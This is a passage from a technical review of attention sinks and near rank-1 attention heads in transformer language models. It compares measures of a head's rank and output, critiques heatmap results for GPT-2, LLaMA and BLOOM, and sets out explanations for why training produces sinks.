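As calculated earlier, a causal head that averages evenly over 100 tokens has at most 77 per cent of the sum of squares in its first direction. Sanyal and colleagues describe collapsed heads as averaging almost uniformly, but this head would fall below even the lowest cut-off they tried, 80 per cent. Their column-mass results allow a second test of the description, though they make neither comparison themselves.

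The first column of the averaging head has 32 per cent of the sum of squares, the second 12 per cent and the third 7 per cent. It takes 30 columns to reach 90 per cent, so m* = 30. The head's sink score is only about 0.05. In many deep layers of the GPT-2 models, by contrast, the average m* was close to 1. GPT-2 Medium has 16 heads per layer, so if 15 of them had m* = 1 and one averaged evenly, the layer's average would be 2.8. A layer whose average is close to 1 therefore cannot contain even one head that averages evenly on most texts.

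"Near-uniform averaging" is therefore the wrong description of the whole attention matrix in these layers, though it may still describe the attention that doesn't go to the sink. Sanyal and colleagues say in a list of frequently asked questions that collapsed heads have a sink and that all the other tokens receive nearly equal attention.

Such a mixture can contain a lot of averaging. Suppose that in a 100-token text every token after the first puts 40 per cent of its weight on the first token and spreads the other 60 per cent evenly over the rest of the tokens it can attend to. The first column then has just over 90 per cent of the sum of squares, so k* and m* are both 1, although most of the attention is spread evenly over the other tokens. The reported measures therefore can't distinguish this head from one that puts 99 per cent of its weight on the first token. Example attention maps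 from one collapsed layer, layer 30 of GPT-2 XLarge, look more like the 99 per cent case, with almost all the attention on the first token, but they cover only that layer.

### From attention weights to head outputs

The difference between those two heads matters because of the value vectors. With vⱼ for token j's value vector, the head's output at token i is the weighted sum

Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ

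If v₁ is zero, the first term disappears, and the output comes entirely from the tokens other than the sink. In the 40/60 example, the output is then 0.6 times an even average of those tokens' value vectors. "Near-uniform averaging" would accurately describe that output, even though it describes the attention matrix poorly.

A head with a near rank-1 attention matrix can also have a high-rank output that differs for every token. If every token puts 75 per cent of its weight on the first token and 25 per cent on itself, the attention matrix has k* = 1. If the first token's value vector, v₁, is zero, the output at every later token is a quarter of that token's own value vector. The matrix of outputs then has the same rank as the matrix of the later tokens' value vectors, which can be as high as 64 in GPT-2 small.

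In trained models, v₁ is small but not zero. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3 8B the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the sink's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model.

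These ratios determine when the other tokens contribute more to the output than the sink does. Call the ratio λ, and suppose the other value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The sink then contributes a vector of length λs, and the n other tokens together contribute one of length (1 − s)/√n. By the same algebra as before, the others' contribution is longer whenever the first column has less than 1/(1 + λ²) of the sum of squares, which is 92 per cent for λ = 0.30, 99 per cent for λ = 0.10 and 99.8 per cent for λ = 0.05. With a typical sink, a head can have well over 90 per cent of its attention matrix's sum of squares in one direction while its output comes mostly from other tokens.

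It is reasonable to assume that the value vectors are at right angles in LLaMA and Mistral, where Mudarisov and colleagues report a median cosine of about 0.1 between those of ordinary tokens. In Gemma the median is about 0.4, so the vectors point partly in the same direction. This makes the other tokens' combined contribution longer than the calculation assumes, which raises the limit.

The value vector of the sink also tends to point slightly away from the rest, with a median cosine of −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that the sink therefore does more than absorb unused attention, because it cancels part of what the other tokens contribute. They propose a measure that takes account of this. The contribution of token j to the output oᵢ is

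cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (length of vⱼ / length of oᵢ) × cosine of the angle between vⱼ and oᵢ

where vⱼ is the value vector after the output matrix has mapped it back to the residual stream. The contributions at each position add up to 1, but individual ones can be negative. In the two heads of Llama-3.1-8B that they plot, the first token receives much of the attention and contributes very little.

To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of some tokens to zero in every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded the change in perplexity. If a measure is good, removing its highest-ranked tokens should change perplexity a lot, and removing its lowest-ranked tokens should change it little. Contribution weights did best on both tests at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The main experiment left the sink tokens in place, so it supports the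 measure for ordinary tokens but not directly for sinks.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already raised the underlying objection to attention weights, that a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. It offers this as an explanation for an earlier finding that changing BERT's very large weights on separator markers did not affect the model's predictions.

### Measuring the outputs themselves

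The simplest measure of a head's output is its size. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take the length of the output vector at each token, average over the tokens, and divide by the average for all heads in the layer. The division is needed because typical lengths vary greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

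Measures based on attention weights select different heads from measures based on head outputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 measures on Llama-3.1-8B, including the sink score, row entropy and output size, setting each threshold to flag about 10 per cent of heads. For any pair of measures, the heads that both flagged made up at most 58 per cent of the heads that at least one flagged.

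The size of a head's output is also independent of its rank. In the example where each token keeps a quarter of its own value vector, the output is fairly small but can have full rank. A head whose sink has a long value vector produces a large output that is nearly the same for every token, and therefore close to rank 1.

One can test whether a head gives different tokens different information by measuring the rank of its output directly. The output is a matrix with T rows and 64 or 128 columns, so a singular value decomposition takes little compute. One should first subtract the average row, because a large vector that the head adds to every token could otherwise dominate the result and hide the differences between tokens. For a perfect sink, nothing remains after the subtraction and the rank is meaningless, so one should also report the size of the remainder.

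*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures the rank of the combined output of all the heads in a layer, rather than of a single attention matrix. Wang, Ge and colleagues collected 10 million output vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted the mean and computed the effective rank from the unsquared singular values. The effective rank was about 60 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families.

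They also measured how many dimensions the model needs. Removing the attention output raised the prediction loss. Restoring the largest 39.1 per cent of its singular directions, about 1,600 dimensions, undid more than 99 per cent of that increase, whereas the MLP output needed 95.3 per cent of its directions and the residual stream 96.9 per cent. Attention outputs are therefore compressible, but far from rank 1.

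Low-rank attention outputs do not confirm that attention matrices collapse. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank to the output matrix, which further compresses the combined head outputs. They also use vectors from many texts and subtract the mean, which removes any constant vector that a sink adds to all of them. In principle, a layer could have near rank-1 attention matrices and high-rank outputs, or the reverse. Li and Yao show algebraically that the singular values of a layer's output depend on the value vectors, the output matrix and the overlap between heads, as well as on the attention matrices.

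### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the attention matrix near rank 1? | k* at a stated τ, with the stable rank to show the distance from the cut-off |
| Is there any variation outside the main direction, however small? | Effective rank with plain singular values |
| Does a single token account for the low rank? | Column mass |
| How much attention does the first token receive? | Sink score, at a fixed text length |
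| Which tokens does the head's output come from? | Contribution weights |
| How much does the head add to the residual stream? | Output size relative to the layer's average |
| Does the head give different tokens different information? | Stable rank and size of the output after subtracting its mean |

A study of redundancy can use the stable rank of the attention matrix to identify the heads that Sanyal and colleagues would call collapsed. It can then use the size of the mean-subtracted output to find which of those heads still add something that varies between tokens.

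## Drawing and reading the head-by-layer heatmap

Measuring the approximate rank of every head in LLaMA-3 8B on 100 texts gives 102,400 numbers. Researchers average these over the texts and plot one coloured cell per head, with layers along one axis and heads along the other. This heatmap shows where in the model the near rank-1 heads are, but it is easy to misread in several ways.

### From one number per head to a grid

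Sanyal and colleagues fill each cell with the head's average approximate rank over their 100 texts. Here is the grid for an invented model with three layers of four heads, counting a head as near rank 1 if its average is at most 1.5:

```
          head 0   head 1   head 2   head 3   MaxRank   near rank 1
layer 0     6.2      9.0      3.1      7.4      9.0       0 of 4
layer 1     1.0      1.0      8.0      1.1      8.0       3 of 4
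layer 2     1.0      1.0      1.0      1.0      1.0       4 of 4
```

Sanyal and colleagues colour near rank-1 heads red and the rest in shades of green, with stronger green for higher rank. This makes the collapsed heads easy to count, but heads with similar ranks get contrasting colours if they fall on either side of the cut-off. Li and Yao use a continuous logarithmic scale for their heatmap of GPT-2, which suits ranks better than a linear one. On a linear scale from 1 to 50, the difference between rank 1 and rank 3 takes up 4 per cent of the colour range, compared with 28 per cent on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale with the cut-off marked on the colour bar lets readers count the collapsed heads and also see how close the others are.

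### What MaxRank hides

For the GPT-2 models, Sanyal and colleagues plot each layer's MaxRank, the highest average rank among its heads, instead of a grid. They call a layer lazy if its MaxRank is 1. In the invented model, MaxRank is 9, 8 and 1 for layers 0, 1 and 2. Layer 1 looks almost as active as layer 0, although three of its four heads have collapsed.

MaxRank = 1 is a strict condition. Since k* is a whole number of at least 1, its average is exactly 1 only if it is 1 on every text. A layer of GPT-2 XLarge has 25 heads, each measured on 100 texts, so all 2,500 matrices would need k* = 1, and a single matrix with k* = 2 would raise MaxRank to 1.01. Sanyal and colleagues seem to apply the condition more loosely. They call the last four layers of GPT-2 Small lazy, although MaxRank averages 1.22 there, so at least one of the four has a MaxRank above 1.

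The condition also gets harder to meet as the number of heads grows. If each head independently had a 90 per cent chance of having collapsed, a layer of 16 heads would have about a 19 per cent chance of being lazy, and a layer of 32 heads about a 3 per cent chance.

Averaging a score over a layer's heads hides how the heads differ. Sok and colleagues summarise each layer by the mean sink score of its heads. A mean of 0.5 could come from a layer where half the heads attend only to the first token and the other half don't attend to it at all, or from one where every head puts half its attention on that token. The share of near rank-1 heads in each layer, as in the last column of the invented grid, is more useful than a mean to report alongside MaxRank.

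### Collapsed layers in GPT-2

Rank collapse in the four GPT-2 models is concentrated near the output. Sanyal and colleagues found rank-1 attention in 3 of the last 12 layers of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and in 22 of the last 24 layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 XLarge. They also report collapse in many deeper layers of GPT-2 Large, without giving a count. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, MaxRank averages 8.40 over the first four layers, 9.48 over the middle four and 1.22 over the last four.

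Sanyal and colleagues trained these models themselves, using the GPT-2 architecture and OpenWebText. The layer counts therefore may not hold for the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI released, which Li and Yao measured and which most people download.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude from comparing Medium and XLarge that collapse gets worse in larger models, but the two models also differ in how much training they received. Both trained for 100,000 steps, with batches of 394,000 tokens for Medium and 128,000 for XLarge. Medium therefore processed about 39 billion tokens and XLarge about 13 billion, although XLarge has four times as many parameters. The difference in collapse could come from size, amount of training, or both.

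### Collapsed heads in larger models

For five models with billions of parameters, Sanyal and colleagues plotted the full grid and reported the share of near rank-1 heads:

| Model, as they name it | Near rank-1 heads |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | about 50% (500 of 1,024) |
| LLaMA-3 3B | about 50% |
| OLMo 1B | about 58% |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | about 58% |
| Falcon-7B | about 75% |

The link given for OLMo leads to AMD-OLMo, which AMD trained from scratch using the OLMo architecture, so the 58 per cent may not hold for the original OLMo or for the OLMo-2 models in the studies of sink scores. The model labelled "LLaMA-3 3B" is Llama-3.2-3B, from a later release than the 8B model.

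The caption for Falcon-7B gives 31 layers of 71 heads, but the model has 32 layers. Someone may have taken the last label on an axis that starts at 0 as the layer count. If the analysis did leave out a layer, the share for the whole model would be between 73 and 76 per cent, so the error hardly matters here.

Sanyal and colleagues measured column mass instead of rank in OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models. For each layer, they averaged m*, the number of columns needed to reach 90 per cent of the mass, over the heads. In the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions, attention in deeper layers was concentrated in few columns. This was strongest in the 13B model, where many attention matrices had nearly all their mass in a single column. All three models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, so differences in the amount of training data do not confound this comparison as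 they do for GPT-2.

These results are layer averages, so they don't give a share of near rank-1 heads to put in the table. Sanyal and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA on texts from RedPajama, the collection the models were trained on, although they describe the test data as outside the training corpus.

### Whole layers and scattered heads

The results for GPT-2 XLarge and LLaMA-3 8B look very different, partly because they are summarised by layer for XLarge and by head for LLaMA-3 8B. If all 25 heads have collapsed in each of XLarge's 22 rank-1 layers, then at least 550 of its 1,200 heads, or 46 per cent, have collapsed, since other layers may contain collapsed heads too. In LLaMA-3 8B, 49 per cent of heads have collapsed, but Sanyal and colleagues say that it may have no lazy layers. Its collapsed heads are spread over many layers, alongside heads of higher rank.

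When every head in a layer has collapsed, the layer's whole attention step is a candidate for removal to make the model smaller. If the collapsed heads are scattered instead, anyone shrinking the model has to select heads individually, because removing a whole layer would also remove heads that behave normally. The heatmap doesn't cover MLPs, so neither pattern is evidence about a layer's MLP.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the different pattern in LLaMA-3 8B to its architecture but don't test this. The models also differ greatly in training, since Meta trained LLaMA-3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

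Li and Yao's heatmap suggests that OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 also mixes low-rank and high-rank heads within layers. At 1,024 tokens, the highest median stable rank in a typical layer is 4.2 times the lowest. Stable rank is never below 1, so at least six of the 12 layers contain a head with a stable rank above 4.2. The first singular direction of such a head holds less than a quarter of the total, so those six layers cannot be lazy at this length. For the effective rank computed from plain singular values, the median ratio is larger, at 6.57.

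### The band of first-token heads in BLOOM

In most models, the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7, together with their parts of the output matrix, doesn't change the function the model computes. A stripe of red cells at head 5 through several layers of GPT-2 is therefore a coincidence, and Li and Yao warn in their caption that head numbers don't correspond across layers. Sorting each layer's heads by rank often makes the grid easier to read.

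BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, is an exception. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, mapped the sink score of every head in four BLOOM models. Heads with a score above 0.5 form a band at similar head numbers in most layers:

| Parameters | Heads per layer | Main band (numbered from 0) | Share of heads affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 16 | 9–15 | 44% |
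| 1.7 billion | 16 | 9–15 | 36% |
| 3 billion | 32 | 20–30 | 38% |
| 7.1 billion | 32 | 21–30 | 31% |

In the 1.7B model, 136 of the 384 heads score between 0.5 and 0.95, and three score higher. The band between layers 5 and 22 covers 126 cells, and Schallon selected 108 of them as collapsed heads to try to repair. This third of the grid therefore contains more than three quarters of the first-token heads.

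The band follows from BLOOM's method of encoding position, ALiBi (attention with linear biases). ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own slope:

slope of head h = 2^(−8(h + 1)/H)

where H is the number of heads per layer. With 16 heads, the slope falls from 0.71 for head 0 to 0.004 for head 15. For a token 100 positions back, head 0 subtracts about 71 from the score, which reduces the weight to practically nothing after the softmax. Head 15 subtracts only 0.39.

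The slope values in Schallon's paper show that the heads in this band have some of the shallowest slopes, although the paper explains the band by saying that they have the steepest. Shallow slopes explain it better, because a head can attend to a first token far behind it only if its slope is shallow. The penalty itself doesn't attract attention to the first token, which is the most distant and therefore receives the largest penalty.

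Although the band starts at different head numbers, its starting slope is similar in all four models, which supports this account. The slope is 0.031 at head 9 of 16, 0.026 at head 20 of 32, and 0.022 at head 21 of 32. But head 31, which has the shallowest slope in the two larger models, is outside the band, and the slopes alone don't explain why.

Most of the 139 heads are probably near rank 1, although Schallon did not measure rank. Most BLOOM heads score either close to 0 or above 0.8, and a weight of 75 per cent on the first token in every row is enough for k* = 1. Heads that score just above 0.5 may not be near rank 1.

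Schallon argues that the 0.5 threshold hardly matters because few heads score in the middle of the range. But in layers 5 to 22 of the 1.7B model, the 18 heads numbered 5 all score between 0.17 and 0.67, and raising the threshold to 0.6 would reclassify at least three of them. The map also comes from a single prompt. Schallon reports that other prompts give stable results but provides no figures.

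### Sink shapes in GPT-2 and Qwen

A heatmap can show categories instead of numbers. In *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, Ermakov (2026) labelled every head in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B by matching its attention matrix to one of nine shapes, such as a band along the diagonal or a set of square blocks. For each shape, an algorithm reordered the tokens to fit as much of the sum of squared attention weights as possible inside it. The head received the label of the shape that fit best after a penalty for covering a large area.

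A sink has the "arrowhead" shape, which consists of the first row, the first column and the diagonal. On 20 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens, the method gave this label to 69 per cent of head and passage pairs in GPT-2, 67 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In a test on artificial matrices, it recognised all 20 sink heads.

These percentages don't measure the share of near rank-1 heads, because the arrowhead includes the diagonal. Suppose every token in a 100-token text splits its attention equally between the first token and itself. The attention matrix fits the arrowhead perfectly, but its approximate rank is 79.

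In all three models, block shapes dominate the first three or four layers and arrowheads dominate most later ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, blocks dominate again in the last two layers. Most heads with a block label attend to a wide range of nearby tokens.

A per-layer maximum such as MaxRank can hide what most heads in a layer do. In the GPT-2 Small that Sanyal and colleagues trained, MaxRank is highest in the middle four layers, where it averages 9.48. In OpenAI's version, according to Ermakov, the sink is already the most common shape in those layers. The two models have different weights, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a layer with mostly sink heads and one or two high-rank heads would produce both results.

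### Averages that hide a mixture

A cell's average can describe none of the texts behind it. If a head has rank 1 on 80 texts and rank 20 on the other 20, its average is

(80 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 4.8

A head with a rank of 4 or 5 on every text would have the same colour as the mixed head. Using the median doesn't solve the problem, since the mixed head's median is 1 and the map would not show its activity on 20 texts. A second heatmap of the share of texts with k* = 1, which the sampling protocol already records, would distinguish the two heads.

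Ermakov found a real mixture of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B. When the tokens stayed in their original order, so that only a sink on the first token could match the arrowhead, the sink label applied to 61 per cent of pairs overall. The share was 82 per cent on 15 of the 20 passages and below 2 per cent on the other five, which all began with the word "The" and had their sink on a token other than the first. When the algorithm could reorder the tokens, the share was between 77 and 83 per cent on every passage.

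A heatmap of first-token sink scores would therefore suggest that the heads behaved differently on these passages, when the main change was in the position of the sink.

Ermakov also maps how often each head keeps its most common label. Heads labelled as sinks kept that label on 96 to 99 per cent of the 512-token passages, compared with 64 to 74 per cent for other heads. The most common label stayed the same between 128 and 512 tokens for 91 to 95 per cent of heads. Sink shapes are therefore stable across Wikipedia passages, but the experiment doesn't show whether they persist on code or conversation.

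### The missing cut-off for "near rank-1"

Sanyal and colleagues define a lazy layer exactly, but they give no numerical cut-off for colouring a single head red. Their threshold τ = 0.90 determines a head's rank on each text, but not how close to 1 its average over 100 texts has to be. A head can average 1.5 by having rank 1 on half the texts and rank 2 on the other half, or by having rank 1 on 99 texts and rank 51 on the last. It is unclear whether such heads are among the 500 in LLaMA-3 8B.

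In the invented grid, lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 1.05 reduces the number of near rank-1 heads from seven to six. The effect on the real models depends on how many heads have averages slightly above 1. Without knowing the cut-off, other researchers can't reproduce the percentages exactly or compare them with their own counts.

The rule for classifying heads can be stated in one sentence. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), for example, classifies heads as sink heads, self-attention heads or neither, with a threshold of 0.5 for both types. For a rank heatmap, the rule could be that a head is near rank 1 if k* = 1 at τ = 0.90 on at least 95 per cent of texts.

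### Heads that share keys

A count such as 500 of 1,024 heads can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. In LLaMA-3 8B, the 32 heads of a layer share their keys and values in eight groups of four, so the model's 1,024 attention matrices per text are computed from only 256 sets of keys. If the first token's key gives high scores with most queries, all four heads in a group may develop a sink together, although their separate queries can still make them differ.

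Falcon-7B goes further and shares a single set of keys across all 71 heads in a layer. It also has the highest share of near rank-1 heads of the five models, but one model is not enough evidence to link the two.

Groups also limit how one can rearrange the grid. The software usually numbers the heads in a group consecutively, so four neighbouring red cells in LLaMA-3 may reflect one shared key. It is better to keep each group together when sorting, draw lines between groups, and report both the number of collapsed heads and the number of groups in which every head has collapsed.

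### An untrained copy as a control

To see how much of the pattern in a trained model's heatmap comes from training, one can compare it with the heatmap of a model that has the same architecture but random starting weights, using the same texts and colour scale. Sanyal and colleagues report no such control.

With the usual small starting weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so each token attends almost evenly to itself and the tokens before it. If attention is exactly even over 100 tokens, the first singular direction holds about 51 per cent of the sum of squares, and the approximate rank is 5. Slightly uneven attention raises the approximate rank further. The heatmap of an untrained model should therefore show no near rank-1 heads, and any in the trained model would result from training.

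The control also reveals a missing causal mask. Without the mask, a head that attends equally to every token has a rank-1 attention matrix, so nearly the whole untrained grid would turn red. Running the control through the code that Sanyal and colleagues used for LLaMA-3 8B would show whether their 500 near rank-1 heads come from masked matrices.

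## Why trained heads end up nearly rank-1

An untrained GPT-style model should have no near rank-1 heads, so training must produce them. Some researchers explain what a model gains when a head gives most of its attention to the first token (an attention sink), while others trace the weights and activations that produce this pattern. Most of these explanations are compatible, but researchers disagree about whether softmax causes attention sinks and whether a model needs them.

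### Attention weights must sum to 1

Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant to its function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. At most positions it isn't, so the head has to put its weight on tokens that are irrelevant to its function.

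If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of the earlier tokens' value vectors to the residual stream. Suppose these vectors have length 1. If the cosine between any two of them is 0.1, typical of LLaMA and Mistral, the average of 100 has length 0.33. At a cosine of 0.4, typical of Gemma, it has length 0.64. This output would also change with the text, so it would act as noise.

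Attending to the first token avoids most of this. Under the causal mask, it is the only token that every other token can attend to, and its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. In the Gemma head, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token outputs nearly the same vector, close to zero, at every position. Barbero and colleagues call this an approximate "no-op", an operation that does nothing. When most rows of the attention matrix put nearly all their weight on the first token, the matrix is close to rank 1.

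Gu and colleagues found that other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key, so their dot products with it are large even though this key, too, has a small norm. The key therefore works like a bias that raises the first column's scores almost regardless of the query.

If the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks, removing it should prevent them. Guo and colleagues eliminated the sink in their one-layer model by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. They also cite experiments in which Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid and saw no sinks in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Gated attention and versions of softmax that let the weights sum to less than 1 are based on the same idea.

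### Mutual reinforcement during training

Guo and colleagues offered an early explanation of how training produces this arrangement. In their one-layer model, the attention head copies the preceding character after any of three trigger characters, and the MLP makes the other predictions. The head is therefore not needed after most characters.

They argue that attention to the first token and the shrinking of its value vector then reinforce each other:

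1. At a position with nothing to copy, the head gives the first token some weight. The first token's value vector adds an unwanted term to the output, so training shortens it.
2. Once this vector is shorter, moving more weight onto the first token makes the unwanted output smaller, so training raises the first token's score.
3. With more weight on the first token, any remaining length in its value vector does more harm, so training shortens it further.

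The process settles when nearly all other tokens give the first token the same score. Guo and colleagues saw the value vector shrink and the scores converge during OLMo-7B's training as well. Their theory predicts that the first token's lead in score grows logarithmically with training time, but the OLMo results on this were inconclusive.

According to *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, the proof applies only near the end of training, when the head already attends somewhat to the first token. Mutual reinforcement can therefore explain why a weak sink grows, but not why the first token gets its initial advantage.

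### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit this mixing, which otherwise increases with depth and text length. If they are right, heads with near rank-1 attention matrices help prevent representation collapse by leaving the token vectors distinct.

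Their argument uses a bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

effect on token j ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all routes from i to j of the product of the weights along the route)

Here C limits how much any layer can stretch a vector. A route consists of one token per layer, and its weights are attention weights, with an extra term for the skip connection when the route stays at the same token. If each layer has one head that puts 80 per cent of its weight on the first token, routes that move between ordinary tokens in three layers carry a combined weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008. Without a sink they could carry up to 1. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them too.

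To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. When they left out the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. But when they trained a small model with that token always first and then removed it, the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on the token to a similar degree, the change may have spread further partly because the model was no longer working properly.

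They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although the validation losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a sink score above 0.8 rises with size:

| Model | Heads | Sink score above 0.8 |
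|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

Heads with scores this high are probably near rank 1. The 46 per cent for the 8B model is close to the 49 per cent of heads that Sanyal and colleagues counted as near rank 1 in LLaMA-3 8B.

The Llama results fit the limit on mixing, but also the simpler no-op explanation. The number of heads below the threshold grows with model size, from about 550 to 1,360 and then 3,500, so larger models could have more specialised heads that are each idle on most text.

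Another set of training runs suggests that a model's performance doesn't depend closely on how many of its heads have first-token sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, varying how they packed documents into training sequences. Two of the models reached the same validation loss, 2.67, although 28 per cent of heads had a sink score above 0.3 in one and 91 per cent in the other. The model with fewer first-token sinks may have had sinks on other tokens, which aren't included in this count.

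*Sink vs. diagonal patterns* supports the premise that dense attention makes tokens more alike, although a head's value and output weights can in theory counteract this effect. In most heads of LLaMA-3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, token vectors became more similar as attention moved from each token attending only to itself towards an even spread across tokens.

The need to limit mixing doesn't explain why idle heads form sinks by attending to the first token, because tokens also don't mix if each attends only to itself. That diagonal pattern has full rank, unlike a sink. The same paper gives two reasons why sinks are more common. Under mild conditions, a head's output is zero if and only if it is a sink. A sink also needs smaller weights than a diagonal pattern in a wide range of settings, and training usually penalises large weights. For a diagonal pattern, each token's query must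 match its own key better than all the others, whereas a sink needs only one key that suits every query.

### How models make the first token stand out

Any word can come first in a text, so a model needs some way to recognise the first position. In many models, the first token's vector has a few coordinates with extremely large values, known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these values appear abruptly in one layer. In Qwen3-4B, they grow several hundredfold in layer 7.

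The normalisation step before the MLP and the MLP itself produce this jump. The normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and at this layer the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates with large factors. The MLP then amplifies the result. Skip connections carry the large values through the later layers, where the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. Its key in each head is therefore nearly constant, so queries from very different texts can match it.

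In Shi and colleagues' results, Qwen3-4B already has a sink in layer 7, where the attention step runs before the MLP that creates the massive activations. Shi and colleagues attribute this earlier sink to the first token's vector already having a consistent direction. Massive activations may therefore strengthen an existing sink, despite their conclusion that massive activations cause sinks.

The direction of the first token's vector can be enough by itself to make a sink possible. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns* reports that in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, this vector has a negative cosine with the vectors of all 256 tokens after it. If those other vectors have positive cosines with one another, as they usually do, a head can give the first token the highest score in every row by reversing the sign of the dot products.

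#### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified specific weights that produce the sink in the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, and each head adds a learned bias b to its queries. Writing qᵢ for the rest of the query and kⱼ for the key, the score before scaling is

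qᵢ · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The second term doesn't depend on i, so it shifts every entry in a column of the score matrix by the same amount. If it raises one column far enough above the others, every row of the attention matrix has most of its weight in that column, and the matrix is near rank 1.

The first column gets this boost. The first layer's MLP makes three of the 768 coordinates in the first position's vector extremely large. In most later layers, the query bias and the key weights together respond most strongly to these three coordinates.

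Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
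|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors in the same way | 0.557 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set the key weights for the three large coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
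| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |

The sink therefore depends on position, not on which word comes first. The circuit is also incomplete, because without the query bias the first token still gets about seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other architectures develop sinks without a query bias, without MLPs or without position encodings, so none of these parts is always necessary. These parts explain how GPT-2 produces a sink, but not why training favours one.

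#### The effect of the causal mask

Most recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so they have no position vectors for an MLP to amplify. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position in five such models. The sinks stayed about as common or became more common.

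They then tested another property of the first token. Because of the causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains its own value vector and no others. At later positions, the output usually mixes several value vectors. Kiya and colleagues forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, using 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens without a beginning-of-sequence token. The table gives the share of heads in which later tokens, together with token 16 itself, put more than 0.3 of their weight on that position on average:

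| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 15% |

The change also produced massive activations at position 16, and the original sink at position 1 mostly remained.

Kiya and colleagues think the cause is the unmixed value vector, not self-attention itself. To separate the two, they used texts that repeat a single token, where mixing has no effect because all the value vectors are the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they inserted a different token, the massive activations appeared before it and subsided after it. The results were consistent in three of the five models but depended on the choice of tokens in Mistral and Pythia.

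They don't show how later parts of the model detect an unmixed vector. The model could detect it by its length, since an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical single vector. An early MLP could respond to this difference and amplify the first token.

### Where the explanations disagree

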